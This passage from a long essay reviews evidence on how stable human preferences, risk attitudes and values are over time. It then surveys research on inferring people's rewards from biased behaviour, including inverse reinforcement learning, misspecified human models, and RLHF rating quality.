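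This is consistent with the finding that the common-ratio effect persists among people who understand the task, because someone can understand a question and still answer with some randomness. But it changes how to interpret the revision experiments. If a violation began as a slip, the person had an underlying preference and would probably correct the slip when reconsidering the choice. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) suggests that slips are common. Across a million decisions in 11,000 choice problems, people chose much more erratically when the gambles were complex, enough to make them look averse to risk when they may not have been.

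This kind of error is also the easiest for a value-learning system to handle, because the Boltzmann-rational model was designed for it. The lopsided pattern misleads only an observer who assumes that each choice shows exactly what the person wants.

### What a revised choice reveals

When someone changes a choice to fit an axiom, they may be going back to a preference they already had, forming a new one, or trying not to look foolish.

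The best evidence that students had a preference before they reconsidered their choices comes from the savings experiment. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that random variation in students' answers fell by 70% between their first choices and the end of the second session, while their average level of caution did not systematically change. We would expect this if students had a fairly stable attitude to risk and reconsidering removed random errors from their answers. But the estimate of average caution was imprecise, and the calculation assumed that everyone's true preferences obey expected utility theory.

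Other revisions look more like new preferences. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched all of them to match the rule. This person seems to have used the rule to settle questions on which they had no firm view, which fits Thoma's suggestion about vague desires. They may be glad to have the rule, but it does not uncover an answer they already had. The people who switched in both directions after reading Savage's or Allais's argument may also have lacked firm views.

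A wish to look consistent probably also explains some revisions, such as those that fitted the reverse of independence. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because people treated the standard and reversed versions of other axioms very differently and their revised choices could affect their pay. People can also sincerely want to be consistent. Someone who cares about following transitivity for its own sake has a value that conflicts with some of their choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that economists study such preferences over rules alongside preferences over gambles.

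A patient's sincere wish for consistent answers may not help the doctor choose a treatment. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to show whether people become more or less cautious when they revise their choices. In the laboratory study, people who had endorsed the independence axiom left nearly half of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved.

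## Studies that follow the same people over years

The doctor with the unconscious patient relied on a survey the patient had once filled in. Even if she could correct those answers perfectly, they would help only if the patient still cared about the same things. Researchers study how long such answers stay valid by asking the same people the same questions again after weeks, years or decades.

### Averages, ranks and noise

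Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal rate their willingness to take risks at thirty and again at forty. The table shows two ways their scores might change.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Correlation with scores at thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At thirty | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | |
| At forty, if everyone grows bolder | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| At forty, if Ann and Cal change places | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The last column is the test-retest correlation, which measures how well people's first scores predict their later position in the group. If everyone grows bolder by the same amount, the correlation is 1, even though everyone's answer has changed. If Ann and Cal swap scores, the group's average stays at 5 and doesn't show the change.

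Noise can also make stable attitudes look unstable. Suppose half of a group has a lasting attitude score of 4 and the other half 6, and that mood or a misread question moves each answer up or down by 1 at random. On a second survey, half of the people will give a different answer, and the test-retest correlation will be only 0.5.

Averaging four such answers on each occasion would raise the correlation to 0.8, because the random errors partly cancel out. With single answers, these errors keep the correlation at 0.5 whether the surveys are a month or ten years apart, whereas lasting changes that build up over time make it fall as the gap grows.

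### Risk and patience

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. In some, people described themselves, for instance as generally seeking or avoiding risks. In others, they reported how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. The rest were laboratory tasks such as choosing between lotteries, mostly for real money. Six months later, 109 participants took all the measures again.

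Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 33 long-running studies with 579,114 respondents. They estimated the reliability of each type of measure, which is the share of differences between people that is not due to random error.

| Type of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Average correlation with other measures of the same type (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
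|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Laboratory task | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measures of different types correlate at only about 0.1 or less on average. Noise explains part of this. The highest correlation expected between two noisy measures of the same thing is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for self-descriptions and tasks is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. The actual figure is far lower, so the tasks probably measure something different from the self-descriptions. Frey and colleagues corrected their own correlations for noise and still found a clear gap.

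They also statistically extracted a general tendency to take risks from all the measures together. Its test-retest correlation was 0.85. It helped explain how people described themselves and how often they took real risks, but it explained little or nothing about their choices in the tasks.

This is awkward for economists, who have usually trusted choices more than talk because talk has no consequences. One explanation is that people describe themselves from memories of many real situations, while a task records a preference they construct on the spot. Another is that people have a steady but mistaken image of themselves. Frey and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, and cite research on impulsivity in which self-descriptions correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by other people, compared with about 0.1 for laboratory tasks.

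There is less evidence on time preference, which is how willing people are to wait for a larger reward. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger studied it over two years with real payments. The group's average choices did not change, and individuals' choices were fairly stable by the standards of such research. Some people did change a good deal, though, and changes in their circumstances did not explain why. Mark Dean and Anja Sautmann also point out that someone who takes the smaller, earlier payment may be short of money that week, in which case the choice reveals little about their patience (cited in Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*).

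### Consistency in the laboratory and the supermarket

Chen and colleagues asked whether consistency itself is a lasting trait. They matched two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 shoppers in southern China with the same people's choices in an experiment. Each shopper decided 22 times how to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

A shopper who buys basket A when basket B would have cost less seems to prefer A. If she later buys B when A would have cost less, no fixed ranking of the baskets can explain both purchases. A consistency index of 1 means a person's choices contain no such conflicts, and lower scores mean costlier conflicts.

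The average score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but how consistently a person chose between accounts was uncorrelated with how consistently they bought meat and vegetables. Scores from different tasks within a second experiment did correlate, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41. In the supermarket, scores from different years correlated only weakly, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.19, though some rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about shoppers' preferences.

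The supermarket test also assumes that tastes stayed the same for two years. A shopper who wants stew in January and salad in July can fail it without making a mistake, and Chen and colleagues found that the season affected the scores. A low score can therefore mean that someone chose badly or that their tastes changed.

### Personal values over a decade

Most research on broader aims uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) are opposite power and achievement. Hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement.

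Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. People's scores on a value correlated at 0.53 on average from one survey to the next (one to three years later) and at 0.44 over the full twelve years.

The correlation falls only slightly, from 0.53 between neighbouring surveys to 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. If noise in people's answers were the only reason neighbouring surveys didn't correlate perfectly, their underlying values in 2008 and 2020 would correlate at about 0.83 (0.44/0.53). That is an upper estimate, since some of the change between neighbouring surveys was probably real. Even so, it suggests that people's values were considerably more stable than their answers.

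Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of their values at the start and the end. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of people were below 0.47 and a few had almost reversed their ranking. Millennials, who were 16 to 28 at the start, changed most. On average, they came to care less about stimulation and power, and more about security, self-direction, benevolence and universalism.

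Average values change slowly among older adults. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same Dutch panel. The average for the fastest-changing value shifted by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation in eleven years. About half of the variation in answers came from the same people answering differently at different times. They interpret this as value change, but passing moods and misread questions also change people's answers. Steady individual trends accounted for only about 1–2% of the total variation.

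In Germany, people's values also change less as they get older. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two panels, one lasting 18 years and the other 26, and found that values kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about status and success.

Researchers disagree about why older and younger people hold different values. Using data from the same panel, Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of it to ageing. A person's age is the survey year minus their year of birth, so researchers cannot separate the effects of age, generation and historical period without an extra assumption.

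Major events can change values faster. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study in which young Israelis gave more importance to security, tradition and power, and less to benevolence and self-direction, during the 2006 war with Lebanon. Security became more important to Finnish adolescents after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its importance soon returned to its earlier level. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists serious illness, migration and military service among other events that have changed people's values. Only repeated surveys long after such an event can show whether the change lasts.

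### Do survey answers express lasting opinions?

In the 1950s, the political scientist Philip Converse and his colleagues interviewed the same Americans several times, about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Loyalty to a political party was much more stable. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random.

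Taken literally, his explanation implies that about 30% of people had a lasting opinion and 70% were guessing. Half of the guessers would take the same side twice by chance, which gives 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65, or 13 in 20. Critics such as Christopher Achen replied that people had real opinions and that vague questions measured them badly. If everyone had a lasting opinion but gave an answer that didn't match it 23% of the time, about 13 in 20 would also take the same side twice. If opinion were evenly divided, a third interview would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that about 48% of people would take the same side all three times.

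Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked instead whether changes last. They compared two models of how a person answers the same question over time:

- active updating: this answer = last answer + new influences
- settled dispositions: this answer = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences

Suppose a man supports a policy in 2006, opposes it in 2008 and is asked again in 2010. If he is an active updater, his 2008 answer replaces his 2006 answer as the best guide to what he will say in 2010. If he has a settled disposition, the two earlier answers are equally informative, because both are noisy signs of the same baseline.

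Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. The answers were more consistent with settled dispositions than with lasting change, and most apparent changes were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behaviour such as churchgoing than in private attitudes.

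A person can have a settled disposition without having an opinion. Someone who guesses at random every time has a fixed baseline halfway between yes and no, and someone who constructs an answer from the same few considerations each time will seem to have a steady view. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* tries to measure how common durable opinions and answers constructed on the spot are across 544 questions.

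Short panels may also miss changes that are rare but lasting. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that studies with longer panels increasingly find changes after major life transitions. Using six such panels, he proposes a model in which early experience has a strong, lasting influence but adults can still change.

### How much people expect to change

People may misjudge how stable their own values are. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People generally reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion", because people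 seemed to think they had finished changing.

The researchers compared different people, so the gap between predicted and remembered change could exist because memory exaggerates past change. For personality, they checked their results against a survey that had followed people for about a decade, and concluded that people had predicted too little change. They had no such check for values.

Another objection is that the method can count people who expect to change as predicting no change. Participants made their predictions by answering a questionnaire as they expected to answer it in ten years. Suppose a woman is sure that her concern for tradition will move by a point but has no idea in which direction. Her best single guess is her present score, which the researchers would count as a prediction of no change. They therefore asked another group directly how much their values had changed or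 would change, and the gap remained. But answers to that question depend heavily on memory, so it is still unclear how far people underestimate changes in their values.

### Stable habits and stable errors

People's broad priorities last longer than their answers to particular questions. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that Dutch men and women of different ages placed benevolence and universalism near the top and achievement and stimulation near the bottom. A general willingness to take risks is also more stable than choices between lotteries. But broad priorities don't settle many decisions, including the doctor's choice between a safe treatment and a risky one.

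Stability also doesn't show that a pattern of behaviour expresses a value. Smoking was the most reliable of all the risk measures that Bagaïni and colleagues examined, at 0.91, yet many smokers wish they could stop. Stable behaviour can also come from a bias, as when a woman who believes in the gambler's fallacy bets on tails after every run of heads for fifty years.

The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that most risk tasks tend to classify random choices as risk-seeking. Someone who often makes mistakes in such tasks could therefore seem to have a lasting taste for risk when researchers test them repeatedly.

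## Tests of algorithms that infer goals from biased behaviour

If a woman smokes every day but wishes she could stop, a simple learning algorithm will infer that she values smoking. Computer scientists have tried to avoid this mistake by designing algorithms that infer a person's rewards and biases together. They usually test these algorithms on simulated people, whose reward functions the programmers wrote. Such a test can show that an algorithm finds a reward function when there is one, but not that real people have one.

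### Two rewards and a delay

Suppose a person values a reward of size R that arrives in D days at

R / (1 + D).

Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. A reward's value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that, so the person's choice between two rewards can depend on how far away both are.

| | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward | Choice |
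|---|---|---|---|
| 5 today or 9 tomorrow | 5/1 = 5 | 9/2 = 4.5 | Smaller |
| 5 in ten days or 9 in eleven | 5/11 = 0.45 | 9/12 = 0.75 | Larger |

An algorithm that ignores delay records only which reward the person picks. If it observes equal numbers of each kind of choice, the person picks each reward half the time, which under the Boltzmann-rational model suggests that the rewards are worth the same. If most of the choices were between today and tomorrow, the algorithm would infer that the smaller reward was worth more, and further observations would only strengthen that inference.

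Now suppose the algorithm knows the discounting formula but not the sizes of the rewards. Call the smaller one s and the larger one l. Taking s today implies that s > l/2, and choosing l in the distant case implies that l/12 > s/11. Together these give

1.09s < l < 2s.

The algorithm correctly infers that l is worth more, and it can narrow the range of possible values using choices at other delays. This person is indifferent between the two when s is six hours away and l comes a day after s. At that point s/1.25 = l/2.25, so l = 1.8s, which matches the true ratio of 9 to 5.

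This answer depends on treating impatience as a bias. Someone who needs 5 tonight for the fare home could make the same choices without any error, and the formula would fit those choices just as well. The algorithm would still conclude that this person would be better off waiting, because its programmer put discounting in the planner rather than the reward function.

### Explaining behaviour by temptation

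*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early algorithm that allows for this kind of discounting. Its input is a person's route across a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives some reward on arrival and some a moment later, so a donut can be tempting from nearby even if the cafe is better overall. From the route, the algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error.

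The algorithm also models whether people foresee their own temptation. A naive person sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In one example, a person went to the donut shop on two walks and took the longer route to the cafe on a third. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, because avoiding temptation would explain the detour. A version that did not model discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as random error.

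Evans and colleagues had no true reward to compare these answers with, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three walks. A slim majority at best, 54% with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, thought the person preferred the cafe. Agreement with human judges is evidence that an algorithm has captured some of the assumptions people make about one another, but those assumptions could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

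When another group saw a single walk with no background information, they didn't always think of temptation. They more often explained the walk by a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, or by a preference for one branch.

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans showed how much the choice of model can matter. They simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. One algorithm modelled her as rational apart from random errors. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since a rational person would do it immediately or never. When she did it, the algorithm treated the whole sequence as random error, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

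### Learning the bias from data

These algorithms work only if the programmer already knows which biases to include. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to use a neural network to learn the whole planner from behaviour. They had to add assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This limits the possible planners, but it does not rule out the perfect anti-optimiser. In one version of the method, they therefore also assumed that the person's rewards in some tasks were already known. In another, they assumed that people are close to rational, and began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

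The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. There were twelve kinds of people: a rational one, five with different biases, and a noisier version of each. Shah and colleagues scored each algorithm by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each algorithm predicted people's moves on new grids. The table gives predictions for the naive discounter, who gives in to nearby temptations without foreseeing them.

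| How the algorithm treats the planner | Share of true reward earned, average over all twelve | Share of true reward earned, naive discounter | Moves predicted correctly, naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a rational planner | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Starts from a rational planner, then learns planner and rewards together | 86% | 88% | 62% |
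| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% | 3% | 71% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, as long as the algorithm had known rewards or a rational starting point. Without either, it recovered almost none of the reward but predicted the naive discounter's moves best. One would expect this from Christiano's argument about accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate why it can happen. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, an algorithm that infers they enjoy boring work is right 99% of the time. An algorithm that identifies the goal but makes a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily do worse.

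The neural network was also an imprecise planner. An exact planner that assumed rationality recovered 98% of the reward from the rational person, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact planner also did better on all five biased people without added noise, despite having the wrong model of them. But it recovered only 9% from the noisy version of the rational person. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases improved results, but not by enough to make up for the loss from approximate planning, and that better networks might change this.

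Better networks would still need known rewards. In the version that used known rewards, the programmers supplied the true reward function for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. To do the same for real people, someone would first have to know what those people valued in thousands of situations.

### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

In the example with two rewards, someone who ignored delay would always take the larger one, which would show that it was worth more but not how much more. An observer who understands the impatient person's bias can learn more, because that person's choices show that the larger reward is worth between 1.09 and 2 times as much as the smaller one.

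Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from rationality, including random error, optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control, in small randomly generated environments. For all but one of them, at some strength of the bias, an algorithm with a correct model of the bias learned more about the rewards from a biased person than it could from a rational one. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses based on prospect theory.

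In another simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the same two cars whether they care a lot about speed or a little. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed tries to overtake the car in front by leaving the road, while one who cares less merges normally. With four possible reward functions, the behaviour of the most short-sighted drivers provided about half the information needed to tell which one was correct, while that of drivers who planned furthest ahead provided almost none.

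But a bias can be very misleading if the algorithm has the wrong model of it. When Chan and colleagues modelled systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, which treats their errors as random, the algorithm often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually still worked better than one that assumed random errors.

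In all these comparisons, the programmers chose both the true reward and the bias. The results show how much behaviour can reveal about a reward function given a good enough model of the person, but not how to get such a model.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

A model is misspecified if it leaves out the way a person behaves, which can happen even when the person has no unusual bias. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a cafe, not knowing it has closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew might infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. An algorithm that doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that someone who keeps resetting their password enjoys it.

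No model of a person will be perfect, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much small errors in the model matter. They proved a pessimistic theorem for actions that vary continuously, like the pressure on a car's accelerator. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose rewards the algorithm gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

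The proof constructs a hypothetical person whose action probabilities, under some reward functions, spike sharply at each recorded action. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly affect the person's overall behaviour. But the algorithm uses only the recorded actions, so the spikes can completely change which reward function fits best. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the spikes would have to match whichever actions happened to be recorded.

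Their optimistic theorem rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better should not lead them to choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour,

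where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, but the expected relationship appeared in simulations with several natural biases. One of the simulated people was still learning the task, a case for which Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved guarantees.

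Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the algorithm had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm's inferences became more accurate as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect one to one that imitated these people. This is encouraging, but it shows only that an algorithm can allow for people's errors when they pursue a goal they have been given, which is closer to the case of the energy tariffs than to the mug.

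Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact conditions under which an algorithm can tolerate a wrong model. Let f be the algorithm's model and g the person's actual planner, each of which turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose that f would lead to the correct ranking of all policies if it were the right model. Given unlimited data, an algorithm using f is then certain to infer the correct ranking from a person who follows g, and never to see behaviour that f rules out, if and only if

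g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R,

where t is a rule that changes a reward function only in these ways:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving, after allowing for the ordinary discounting of future rewards
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward

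In other words, the person has to behave exactly as the model would predict for someone with slightly different rewards but the same ranking of policies. The last two changes make no difference to Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and multiplying all rewards has the same effect as changing beta. So an algorithm that uses the Boltzmann-rational model and needs to be certain of the full ranking can be wrong only about beta. The person who takes 5 today over 9 tomorrow does not meet this condition, because a Boltzmann-rational person with the same rewards who ignored delay would pick the 9 more often at any positive beta.

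A ranking can be slightly wrong without doing much harm, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measured the size of the errors. They concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They criticised Hong and colleagues for measuring the numerical distance between reward functions, because two that are numerically close can still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, if all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers. They also objected to the assumption by Hong and colleagues that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

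The two groups' results are compatible. A better model of people will often lead to better inferences, as it did in Lunar Lander, but nobody can rely on this without knowing more about how the model is wrong. Both sets of theorems assume that a true reward function produced the behaviour.

### Mistaking means for ends

An algorithm can misread someone who makes no errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case an AI assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

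Standard reward learning tends to confuse what people value with what they expect to lead to it. The usual method, which also underlies RLHF, asks people to compare short pieces of behaviour and assumes that they tend to prefer the piece with the higher total reward. But people also care about where each piece leads. Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the rewards within a piece to the future reward they expect from where it ends. They prove that if such a person compares enough single steps from the same starting points, the standard method learns the expected future reward, plus a constant, instead of the reward itself.

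They show why this matters with an example in which an AI agent moves through three states. It waits in a common state that has no reward, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state, reaches a valuable goal and then returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. Suppose the wait lasts 15 steps on average and each of the other states takes one step, so a full cycle takes 17. The rewards below follow from their equations, with the constant chosen so that the common state is worth 0.

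| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |
| Average per step when repeating the cycle | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Average per step when staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 16.8 |

The intermediate state is unpleasant but leads directly to the goal, so people prefer reaching it to waiting. The algorithm treats this preference as a sign that the state is good in itself. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays in that state forever, which is the worst possible result for the person.

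Even partial confusion can make staying in the intermediate state earn more learned reward than completing the cycle. If the wait lasts 50 steps on average, valuing that state at only 1 is enough, because staying there earns 1 per step, while the full cycle earns (1 + 20)/52, or about 0.4 per step.

Something similar happened in earlier Atari experiments with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The failure was obvious from the game's own score, but there is no such score for a person's values. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who practise resisting their compulsions for longer and longer periods. If the AI learned from professional transcripts that short periods of resistance were good, it might keep arranging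 those and never move the patient on to longer ones.

The theorem about severe failure applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. The failure also requires a goal that the agent can't reach often and a stepping stone where it can stay. Other research suggests the confusion can be harmless. If people's comparisons reflect how much worse each action is than the best one available, and an algorithm learns exactly that measure as its reward, the best policies stay the same. But agents did poorly in experiments where the algorithm learned the measure only approximately.

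Even if Alice is perfectly rational and has stable values, an algorithm can conclude that she values an activity in itself when she does it for the sake of her health, so correcting for bias would not prevent this mistake.

### Resource rationality as a model of the planner

Adding biases to a model one at a time is slow, and nobody has a complete list. Some cognitive scientists propose a general principle, resource rationality, which holds that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. A resource-rational planner chooses the way of thinking with the highest value of

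expected reward from the resulting actions − cost of the thinking.

If the principle is right, many apparent biases could be sensible shortcuts. A driver who ignores a parked car, for example, saves effort and usually loses nothing. Researchers could then predict many mistakes from a few facts about what takes people effort to think about.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested a related model, in which people plan only a few steps ahead and sometimes confuse their goals or slip when they act. In one experiment, participants watched clips of a character searching a maze for one of three gems, some behind locked doors. In one clip, the character wastes a key on the way to the red gem and ends up locked out. Participants and the model both inferred that the red gem was the goal when the character opened the first door. The Boltzmann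 model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, which was still within reach.

Across all the clips, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.87, higher than the Boltzmann model's. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on clips with only slips in action. In another experiment, the character stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and sometimes misspelled it. When it spelled "paer", for example, participants still recognised "pear" as the goal. The experimenters had given each character its goal, so inferences could be checked against it. But like Evans and colleagues, they mainly tested whether the model interprets mistakes as people do.

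*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies a resource-rational model to driving. The simulated driver pays attention to some of the objects on the road and plans as if the rest did not exist. Planning takes more effort with each extra object, so the driver tends to notice those that matter most for reaching the destination safely. The driver can also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, might tend to overlook ice. Attention-aware inverse planning infers these habits from the driver's route.

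Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple grid, with different habits of attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The algorithm estimated the habits for cones and ice well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour revealed little about those habits. The habits that could do the most harm were therefore harder to detect in this test.

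Banerjee and colleagues also tried using standard inverse reinforcement learning to explain the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice. They gave the algorithm the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving over ice, as if the driver enjoyed it. Even the best fit produced driving that was too erratic and crossed the wrong patches. A reward function that could reward every move separately would have fitted perfectly, so this result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. But it shows that a simple explanation based on unusual tastes can fit worse than a simple one based on attention, which is some reason to prefer the explanation based on attention.

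For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes from a public dataset released by the self-driving car company Waymo. The surrounding vehicles followed the paths of real traffic, while a trained AI system drove one car, and the algorithm had to infer that system's biases. The algorithm reliably estimated the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The experiment does not show that the algorithm works for human drivers. The algorithm also knew the reward in advance, so it had to infer only the biases. The researchers leave inferring both together to future work.

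Resource rationality has more basic limits as a way to separate values from biases. Nobody can observe the cost of thinking directly. If researchers can choose any cost that fits, they can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources, and the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem returns. They can reduce this ambiguity by measuring costs separately, for instance by testing how performance changes under time pressure, but they still need a reward function to define the goal of the thinking.

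The principle also doesn't obviously explain every bias. The cake-eater who regrets the cake every morning has had plenty of time to think about it, and remembering that there is fruit in the fridge takes little effort. Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention is even narrower. Its drivers choose what to notice at the start of a journey, never update that choice, and have no other biases.

### Checking the answers with real people

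Chan and colleagues explain why researchers rely so heavily on simulation. Researchers could instead ask people to describe their reward functions, then test whether an algorithm can infer them from behaviour. But the descriptions might themselves be biased, and correcting them would require a theory of those biases. If that theory were wrong, the algorithm could pass the test by reproducing the researchers' mistake.

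Researchers can avoid this by giving people a goal, as in Lunar Lander, or by paying them for correct answers. They could learn a person's biases in such tasks and then use them to interpret choices where nobody knows the goal, much as Shah and colleagues did in simulation. This would work only if people have the same biases in both settings, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The shoppers in southern China give another reason to doubt it, since how consistently they chose in an experiment did not predict how consistently they bought groceries.

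Even if biases carried over perfectly, this would not show that a person had a reward function outside the assigned task. All the simulated people in these tests had a definite reward function, and the algorithms could only choose between possible reward functions. A programmer could model the people whose price for an annoying noise depended on an arbitrary first question by letting the reward depend on that question too, then check whether this improved the predictions. This would be a useful test of whether people's values are stable across contexts, but the programmer would still have to decide whether the first question had changed what people cared about or only biased their answers.

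## Evidence from AI feedback data and live online services

The simulated people in these tests had definite reward functions because programmers had written them. Chatbot companies train their models on real people's ratings, and RLHF fits a reward function to those ratings whether or not the raters had preferences beforehand. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no preference, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine the ratings.

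They divide ratings into four kinds and illustrate these with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

| Kind of rating | What it is | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
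| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully |
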